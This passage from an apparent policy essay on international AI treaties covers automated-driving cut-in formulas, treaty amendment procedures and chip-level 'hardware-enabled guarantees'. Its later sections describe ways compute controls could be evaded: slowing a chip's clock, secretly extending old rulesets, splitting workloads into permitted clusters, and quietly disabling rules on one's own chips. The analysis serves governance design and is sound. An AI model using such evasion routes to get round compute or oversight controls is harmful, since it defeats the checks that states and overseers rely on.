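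The formula follows from basic physics. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose its extra speed v, and it travels another 0.35v metres relative to the other car before it starts braking. Dividing the total distance by v gives a time.

Applying the formula still requires several definitions. In UNECE's text, the measurement is taken when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The formula applies only if the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that and its speed stays constant, so it doesn't cover a vehicle that brakes while cutting in. The original regulation covered such cases with a standard that required the automated car to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

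### Where the constants came from

The 6 m/s² is an assumption about how hard a car can brake. The 0.35 seconds covers the time an automated system needs to perceive the danger and build up that braking, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022). GlobalAutoRegs records that Korea's expert later told the negotiators that the reference deceleration values came from an existing UN regulation on car brakes. Cars that already met that regulation could presumably brake this hard on a dry road.

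A small change in the constant would have mattered. With 5 m/s² in the formula, the threshold for a speed difference of 10 m/s would be 1.35 seconds, and the clause would not require the car to avoid a vehicle that cut in with 1.2 seconds left before a collision. The negotiators knew this. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* shows that Japan, the European Commission and the car industry submitted papers on the draft in January 2020, including proposals on cut-in tests and deceleration thresholds. The terms of the formula were still open in February, and the regulation was adopted in June. Negotiators can evidently settle a formula fast when it covers one manoeuvre and they can borrow a constant from an older rule.

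### Four models of a good driver

The regulation included a simulated driver for cases outside the formula, which manufacturers and authorities could use to tell preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the simulated driver with the formula and two alternatives.

| Model | When it brakes for a vehicle that cuts in | How hard it brakes |
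|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | When the vehicle is 0.3 m inside the lane and time to collision is too short | 6 m/s², after 0.35 s |
| Competent and careful driver | After the vehicle has left its usual zone and if time to collision is under 2 s | About 7.6 m/s², reached over 0.6 s |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye | When both the sideways and forward gaps are below a safe distance | Full braking |
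| Fuzzy Safety Model, from the Centre itself | When the paths are likely to cross and the forward gap is too small | In proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s² |

Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-ins at many combinations of speed and distance. The first two models gave similar results. Neither brakes in anticipation of danger, so both failed to avoid some collisions with vehicles that drifted over slowly from far ahead. The other two avoided these by braking early. But the Mobileye model also caused some collisions when the vehicle ahead was close and drifting very slowly. The self-driving car would have passed before their paths crossed if it had kept its speed, but it braked and was still there when the other vehicle arrived.

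The researchers then tested the models on drone recordings of German motorways and judged the Fuzzy Safety Model the most suitable. Mattas and colleagues report that it went into the proposal to amend the regulation. The comparison was sensible, but the Centre was judging its own model. The recordings also contained no accidents, and the researchers had too little data to calibrate the models.

Even the winning model depended on a judgement about comfortable braking. The paper assumed that a calm driver brakes at 3 m/s², while the amended regulation uses 4 m/s². If a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a car that is travelling at 10 m/s and drifting into its lane, the model starts to brake at a gap of about 79 metres with the paper's value and about 62 metres with the regulation's.

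Both models now in the regulation did worse in an outside test. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes from American driving records and replaced the human driver with each model. In the 34 cases in which it reacted, the competent and careful driver model braked a median of half a second later than the human, and it braked later in 27 of them. It crashed in three cases where the human had avoided a crash. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, and by more than two seconds in five of them.

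The sample was small, but two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, so they were probably not unusually careful, which makes the three crashes look worse. A model that drives worse than ordinary people sets too low a standard for machines. But if the model brakes whenever a car in the next lane drifts slightly, it may classify collisions as preventable that no human could prevent.

The regulation nevertheless contains both models, and manufacturers can take guidance from either. States that disagreed about what a careful driver would do could each find an equation in the annex that matched their view. The two models leave some constructive ambiguity in an exact text, as the unranked speech rules do.

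### From 60 to 130 km/h

In June 2022 the forum raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs records, and allowed the systems to change lanes, but it kept the same cut-in formula. For a car travelling at 130 km/h and another cutting in at 40 km/h, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.4 seconds, or a gap of 61 metres.

The amendment did not extend some other exact requirements to higher speeds. The original table of minimum following distances covered every permitted speed, but the amended table stops at 60 km/h, and national traffic rules apply above that. At up to 60 km/h, the car must still avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but at higher speeds it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". States could extend the regulation partly because they accepted vaguer duties for the harder cases.

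The parties adopted these changes under the 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations. A text needs four-fifths of the votes and then takes effect after about six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. No single state has a veto, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons. The forum changes regulations routinely, and for its June 2026 session the Council of the EU listed possible changes to nearly a hundred of them.

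The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are not parties to the 1958 Agreement. That agreement requires parties that apply a regulation to accept each other's official approvals, while American law lets manufacturers certify their own cars. Both countries belong to a parallel 1998 agreement, whose parties adopt global technical regulations by consensus. A state that votes for a regulation must start a domestic process to consider it, but can decide not to adopt it. The precise rules on lane keeping therefore bind many car-making countries, but not the two that an AI treaty would most need.

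### From formulas to safety cases

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in general, including fully driverless ones, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, numbered 185 in the final draft, covers vehicles from small passenger models to lorries and buses. Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to take effect within about a month, but the usual six-month objection period would delay that until around the start of 2027. A parallel global technical regulation takes much the same approach for the United States and China.

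Neither text relies mainly on formulas. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case, and monitoring after sale than on strict pass or fail tests. Manufacturers must have auditors examine their safety management, and must show that their simulators are credible and that the system poses "no unreasonable risk", in the words of UN News (2026).

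A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a car drives at least as safely in a city at night as a competent and careful driver would. The manufacturer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the sensors detect a pedestrian in dark clothes in time for the car to stop. It supports each smaller claim with evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and explains why together they establish the large one. An assessor can challenge the evidence or the reasoning, or point out a missing claim about, say, a person lying in the road.

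The earlier regulation makes the reason for the change fairly clear. Negotiators can list and model the few dangerous situations that arise on a motorway with a barrier, but a city presents too many. Mattas and colleagues had already warned that performance requirements become harder to set as systems become more complex, and that badly chosen ones could force harmful design choices. The law could instead set an overall accident rate, which would state the goal directly, but it is very hard to prove that a car meets such a rate before it is on sale. By one estimate they cite, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that it was safer than human drivers.

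Regulation No. 157 defines the vague term "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This supplies the kind of default that states struggled to choose in the dam example. States agreed on it more easily here because every country has human drivers and a rough idea of what a good one does.

Safety cases have a poor record when nobody challenges them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A manufacturer could also take a weak case to the most lenient authority, because other parties to the 1958 Agreement have to recognise the approval, whereas a formula would give the same answer whichever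 authority applied it.

Formulas allow a different kind of evasion, since a company can design for the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Mattas and colleagues report that negotiators on automated driving discussed letting authorities test any scenario, instead of a fixed set, to stop manufacturers from designing for known cases. Monitoring cars after sale should also help.

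### What would carry over to general AI systems

The satellite limits show that rival interests can agree on an exact specification, a shared world model and a common verifier. That agreement depended on a quantity that anyone with the right receiver can measure and on motions that physics predicts very well. The cut-in formula also uses distances and speeds that an inspector can measure on a test track. But no instrument measures how far a chatbot has manipulated an official, and general AI systems act in many more settings than cars do. If states found formulas inadequate for city streets, they are unlikely to rely on them for every task an AI system might perform.

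A safety case suits that breadth better, and it could include formal proofs as evidence for the parts that allow them. But it relies on assessors whom the other states trust. Car regulators usually trust each other because they have approved brakes and headlights together for decades. American and Chinese officials would have to extend the same trust to assessments of each other's most sensitive AI systems. They would also lack an obvious default standard, because nobody knows what a competent and careful human would do with abilities that no human has.

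The stakes in both regimes are mostly commercial, which makes mistakes easier to tolerate and resolve. If a power limit is slightly wrong, a television picture freezes or a broadband company loses revenue, and the companies can pay each other, merge or ask for a waiver. A badly chosen braking constant can kill people, but the deaths occur in separate crashes, and each crash gives regulators data for improving the rule. It is not so easy to compensate a government that thinks an AI specification threatens its security, and regulators could not safely wait for AI catastrophes to learn which constants were wrong.

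## Amending a specification that machines enforce

The parties to an AI specification will eventually have to change its text because a constant is wrong or a clause misses a danger. Treaties change slowly even when only people apply them. When machines enforce the text, a change can also void the proofs that running systems depend on, and the machines keep applying the old version until they receive the new one.

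### How treaties usually change

Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention let the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Suppose six of ten parties accept a new limit on training compute. The new limit applies among the six, but the old one still applies between them and the other four. If the new limit is stricter, the six can satisfy both texts by obeying it. If it is looser, they can't exceed the old limit until the other four agree. Article 41 lets some of the parties modify the treaty among themselves, as long as the treaty doesn't forbid it, the other parties keep their rights, and the change doesn't undermine the treaty's purpose.

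Getting each government to accept a text can take years. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) did not enter into force until January 1980.

Technical treaties therefore use shortcuts such as tacit acceptance, in which a change takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, a change to most technical rules counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless it is opposed by more than a third of the parties or by parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An accepted change takes effect six months later, except for states that objected. The previous version of the convention required two-thirds of the parties to actively accept each change, and several sets of amendments never took effect because too few governments accepted them.

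The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical by a decision that binds all of them, including any that voted against it. In September 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of one group of refrigerants by ten years, and the change took effect the following May. Adding a new chemical requires a slower, ordinary amendment, which each state has to ratify. An AI treaty could copy this division, with a quick procedure for changing constants and a slow one for adding clauses, although changing a constant can matter as much as adding a clause.

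The Chemical Weapons Convention has a special procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. The lists stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020 (Kelle, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, 2022). The parties then added several families of nerve agents, including the Novichok type used in Salisbury in March 2018. The dates for the main proposal come from two OPCW documents, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

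| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose the change | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The OPCW's director-general sends out an evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change | 90 |
| 27 November 2019 | All the parties, meeting in conference, adopt it | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The director-general notifies the parties | 420 |
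| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect for every party | 600 |

According to *CWC Treaty Article 15*, a change that the Council recommends is approved if no state objects within 90 days. The Western proposal, which the Council recommended, could have taken effect around October 2019 if no state had objected. But Russia, whose rival proposal the Council did not recommend, objected in April. Under the bargain described in *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Russia dropped the most disputed of its five groups of chemicals but kept another, which the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War. After a year of argument, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in a few seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

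A single objection therefore delayed the change by about eight months but could not block it, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. Six hundred days is reasonably fast for a treaty, but it could be far too slow for AI, and in this case nobody had to redo any proofs when the text changed.

### Loosening is cheaper than tightening

Suppose the parties raise the pressure limit for the tank in the first section from 8 bar to 9. Whatever keeps the pressure below 8 also keeps it below 9, so every existing certificate remains valid. In general, a certificate remains valid after an amendment if every course of events that satisfies the old text also satisfies the new one.

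Tightening a limit may require a new proof. The certificate for an 8-bar limit does not show that the pressure stays below 7.6 bar. The controller in the example keeps the pump on at any reading under 7.5, so it can bring the pressure almost to 7.7. Engineers would have to lower the cut-off to 7.4, install the new version and prove it safe again. If the parties chose a limit of 7.8 instead, the old proof would still work, because it already shows that the pressure stays below 7.7. A developer that proves a stricter limit than the text requires can therefore meet some tighter limits without a new proof.

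Loosening a safety limit is cheaper for system owners than tightening it. If 5,000 systems are certified and each would need a new design and proof costing $200,000, a stricter limit would cost their owners $1 billion, while a looser one would cost them nothing. The owners will lobby their governments against the stricter limit, but the people it would protect may not know they are at risk.

Tightening is still possible. The ozone parties have done it repeatedly, helped by the arrival of substitutes for the banned chemicals, and cheaper automated proof might similarly help AI developers. The parties could also make each certificate expire after, say, one year, so that a stricter text could apply from the next renewal. But cheaper proof wouldn't cover the cost of a redesign, and dangerous systems would keep running on their old certificates until renewal.

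The chemical treaty has no rule for facilities that were already working with a chemical when the parties listed it. The OPCW let such work continue and asked for declarations by 2 October 2020, almost four months after the change took effect, while new facilities had to declare themselves 180 days before they started. A grace period for paperwork does little harm, but if the parties tighten an AI specification because they have learned that some certified systems are dangerous, a grace period lets those systems keep running.

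It isn't always obvious whether an amendment makes a specification stricter or looser. In the formula for safe driving distances, a driver has a few seconds' grace when another vehicle cuts in. A broader definition of "vehicle" makes that rule stricter, while a broader definition of "cut-in" makes it looser. Some amendments do both at once. The software that compares rival drafts could also show the parties, before a vote, which certificates would remain valid.

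Correcting the world model can void certificates too. If the pump turns out to raise the pressure by 0.6 bar per second instead of 0.2, the old controller can let the pressure exceed 8 bar, and the proof fails even though nobody has changed the limit. The treaty therefore needs a procedure for updating the model as well as the specification.

### Is a bug an error or a change?

Suppose the treaty had already entered into force when the drafters of the stop-button clause noticed that their formula did not require a system to restore the button within ten minutes.

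Article 79 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies when states agree that a treaty's text contains an error. The depositary, the office that keeps the treaty, normally tells the parties about the error and the proposed correction. If nobody objects by a deadline, it corrects the text. This procedure is attractive for fixing software bugs because no parliament has to vote again.

But Article 79 suits misprints and faulty translations, where nobody gains from the mistake. A state whose systems rely on the faulty formula can say it signed what it meant to sign. If it objects, the correction would become an amendment, which needs its consent.

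A correction under Article 79 also applies from the beginning unless the states decide otherwise. That is sensible for a misspelt name, but a retroactive correction to the stop-button rule could mean that systems that had left the button off for hours had been in breach all along, despite valid certificates. The parties would probably want corrections to apply only from the day they are made.

The treaty could define an error as a conflict between the formula and the annexed list of agreed cases. If the formula permits a case that the list forbids, such as leaving the button off all day, a technical panel may correct the formula. Any other change would need the parties' consent. This definition would settle whether there is an error, but not always how to fix it. A limit of ten minutes and a limit of twenty both forbid leaving the button off all day, so the panel could choose between them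 only if the list included a case between ten and twenty minutes.

### Fixing a flaw without advertising it

To amend a treaty, a state normally sends its proposal to every other party. A proposal that closes a loophole also reveals it to those parties, even without an explanation, because they can compare the old text with the new.

Governments faced this problem with Novichok agents. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but did not seek to add them to the chemical lists, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and encouraging others to make the agents. In 2009 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the structures in a book, but the lists omitted the agents for another eleven years.

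The eventual amendment was incomplete. One of the new entries names a single Novichok agent instead of the family it belongs to, and in April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that someone could make a close relative that the lists did not cover. That August, an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that apparently fell outside the new entries. The general purpose criterion still covered the agent, but a verifier that checked only the lists would have missed it.

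Software companies often get about 90 days to repair a flaw before whoever found it makes it public. This delay works because the company can write the repair alone. Treaty parties can't hide a flaw in the specification from their rivals while asking those rivals to approve the repair.

The treaty could let a small technical body suspend certificates before explaining why. If a flaw concerns one formula for power grids, the body could suspend all grid certificates for 30 days, which would reveal less than naming the formula. Operators would need safe backup systems. A state could also raise false alarms to hurt a rival, but the parties could reduce that risk by making each suspension apply to all of them and expire automatically.

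Amendments could also make it riskier to exploit a flaw secretly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines ways to build monitoring into AI chips, proposes running improved checks on old usage logs. A state that used a loophole before it was repaired would then risk being caught by the improved check. This could deter a state that wants to keep its reputation, but would do little to deter one that expects to win before anyone reads the logs.

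### Rules that chips enforce

The fullest proposal for updating machine-enforced rules is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), part of a series that ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip would have a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one version, this processor enforces a ruleset. For example, it could block training above a compute threshold unless the model passed certain safety checks.

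Such a ruleset would be narrower than a general safety specification. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program on a chip could judge whether any computation is dangerous, partly because misuse often depends on what people do with the result. They would combine simple rules on the chips with shared evaluation results for the harder questions. But their procedure for changing the rules would be relevant to any specification that machines enforce.

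In the basic design, the chip accepts a new ruleset only if every "approver" has signed it cryptographically. The approvers would be major states or blocs. Requiring every signature stops a majority from, say, slowing down the type of chip that one rival uses. But it also gives each approver a veto, so the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will allow.

Each ruleset also expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip then locks unless it has received a new one. The rules expire because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains, a chip's owner could block any signal telling the chip to stop, but can't supply a signature that the approvers have withheld. Without expiry, a state could wait for others to install stricter rules and then keep its own old ones. The chip needs a reliable clock, since an owner who could slow the clock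 could run the old rules indefinitely.

Three months would give governments little time to agree on each update. At that pace, six rulesets would have been replaced in the time that the Novichok amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention took. National parliaments could not ratify every update, so they would have to leave the decision to officials.

Expiry also lets an approver demand something unrelated in return for its signature. If the others refused, all their chips would lock. A state that had secretly broken the restrictions on its own chips could withhold its signature to disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

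Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current ruleset. This keeps the chips running when negotiations fail. But if a state is cheating by exploiting a flaw in the current ruleset, an extension preserves the flaw, and that state can still veto the repair. They recognise that the risk of such a one-sided failure could make rulesets unacceptable to many key states.

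### Counting signatures

The parties could replace the unanimity rule with a vote. Suppose there are nine states with one vote each, and a new ruleset needs seven votes. Two opponents can't block it, because the other seven states can still approve it, but three can. In general, if k of n votes are needed, it takes n − k + 1 votes to block. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.

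A major power would probably demand three votes of its own, which would restore its veto. It might accept fewer if it were unsure whether it would be outvoted or be part of a majority restraining another state.

The number of signatures needed for an extension matters as much. If it is low, a few states can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres, because the chips could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. If it is high, a few states can block an extension, so that the rules expire and the chips lock. The table shows the trade-off when seven of nine states must sign a new ruleset.

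| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | States that can block an extension | States that must sign both versions for both to be valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |

Requiring five of the nine approvers to sign an extension seems a reasonable compromise. Three states would have to sign both versions of the specification before the two could run side by side, and only a majority could lock the chips by refusing to sign. With three approvers, no threshold works well, since any two could block the third if an extension needed two signatures.

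Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences against double signing. Chips could prove to other states which version they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each state's signing key could be stored in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. The details of the second defence still need research.

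They also consider whether hold-up might be desirable. If AI development could threaten everyone, perhaps it should continue only while all the major states consent. The veto would be more tolerable if it covered only the chips used for research, and if hospitals could keep running AI systems that were already approved.

### Fallbacks and ratchets

An expired chip could revert to a baseline ruleset instead of locking, which would protect those everyday uses. The baseline would be restrictive, but it would always allow small clusters of chips and certain approved workloads, such as running a model that the authorities had confirmed as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline would weaken a state's threat to withhold its signature, because ordinary users would lose much less if the state refused to sign. Major states would still object to being shut out of frontier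 research indefinitely.

The parties cannot fix a mistake in a right that nobody can revoke. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that they could not reliably force users to update a baseline, so if the approved model later proved dangerous, the chips would still run it. A developer might also split a large system into modules that each fit inside a permitted small cluster, though this would probably make the system less capable.

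The approvers might also want limits on future rules, such as a ban on rules that treat some states worse than others. This would reassure a state that lacked a veto. But such a limit would have to be in a layer of the chip's software that nobody can update, so the drafters would have to get it right the first time. Terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" are hard to define exactly, and "disadvantages a particular state" is harder still. For example, a ban on training models with more than 10²⁵ operations applies to everyone but in practice restricts only the few states that could train such a model.

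The simplest rule for amendments is a ratchet, which lets the rules become only more permissive. The parties could create one by never forcing users to install updates, because users would then accept only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect users from abusive new rules. But it would also make the tendency of amendments to favour less safety permanent in the hardware, since nobody could be made to install a stricter rule after a new danger appeared.

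A ratchet that lets rules loosen but never tighten makes sense only if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI incident that convinces governments the danger is real but leaves its extent unclear. The chips might then start by refusing every workload above a moderate size, and the parties would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Even this could fail as algorithms improved, because once-harmless small workloads might become dangerous and the ratchet would prevent the parties from lowering the limit.

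A state could instead bind itself for a fixed term, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls a binding commitment. The chips' owner loads rules that it can't remove for, say, a year, and the chips prove this to other states. If every state renews three months early, a missed renewal gives the others three months' warning. No outside body can impose new rules on the chips, so hold-up is much less of a problem, but a flaw in the rules may last until the term ends.

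### Are enforced rules more stable?

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on rules that chips enforce, even though a ruleset seems harder to abandon than a promise. Under verification, the chips report what they have done but don't block anything.

Their argument rests on a simple model with two rival powers. Each values continued cooperation at 1 and winning an AI race at U. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which an uncontrolled race causes with probability P. If one state breaks the agreement first, the other follows as soon as it finds out. Let w be the first state's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

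U × (1 − P) × w < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, where U = 1.5 and P = 0.1, the agreement is stable if w is below about 74%.

Under a verification agreement, the second state can respond at once because nothing restricts its chips. The first state's chance of winning therefore stays near 50%, and the left-hand side is 0.675. If the first state has secretly found a way to disable the rules on its own chips while the second state's chips still obey them, its chance of winning might rise to 80%. The left-hand side would then be 1.08, and the first state would gain by cheating.

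The result depends heavily on assumed numbers for what governments want. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on w falls from 74% to 61%. Their general claim that cheating is never worthwhile once P exceeds 1/U is also wrong, because their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U. For a state that values winning at 4, the risk of catastrophe must exceed 75%, not 25%, so states that care a lot about winning are harder to restrain than Aarne and Petrie suggest.

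The comparison would also reverse if a few hours of unrestricted computing could give a state a decisive lead. Verification would detect the violation too late, while a ruleset might prevent it. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid lead particularly plausible. They did warn that a verification agreement could collapse very quickly, because all the chips could switch to forbidden work on the same day.

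Their conclusion seems right as long as a state has time to respond to a violation. It is also a reason to keep a formal specification in the verifier, where states can amend it without changing what every chip can run.

### Reservations and withdrawal

A state joining a treaty can sometimes exempt itself from a clause by making a reservation. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with its purpose.

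A state normally declares a reservation by itself. On chips that accept only jointly signed rules, a reservation would have to be a separate ruleset signed by the other approvers. They would rarely agree to exempt a rival's military training runs, and reciprocity would not help them much. They could claim the same exemption in their dealings with that rival, but would still be bound by the original limit toward everyone else, and a chip can't apply two limits to one training run. An AI treaty whose rules are enforced by chips should probably allow no reservations to its formal annex.

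Withdrawal is more difficult, because states insist on being able to leave. A party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause but withdrawal is still allowed, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention requires at least a year's notice. Once a state has left, Article 70 frees it from performing the treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise.

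The chips, however, would go on enforcing the text. To lift their restrictions, the departing state would need signatures from the governments still in the treaty. Aarne and Petrie count this as a strength because no state could leave suddenly. It would have to build new chips without the restrictions, which would give the others time to react. But a state that buys its chips abroad may not be able to do that, in which case withdrawing would have little practical effect for it.

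If every approver must sign each update, a state that has left the treaty could still block changes to the rules. Removing that state from the list of approvers would itself be an update that needs its signature. The treaty should therefore require each state, on joining, to sign an update that removes it as an approver if it leaves.

States could deposit a second signed update that unlocks a departing state's chips after a year. This would keep the right to withdraw meaningful, but it would also create a file that intelligence agencies would want to steal, because it could unlock a whole country's AI chips. Under a verification agreement, a state that wants to leave can instead stop supplying proofs. The other states would know within days and could use their own chips to respond.
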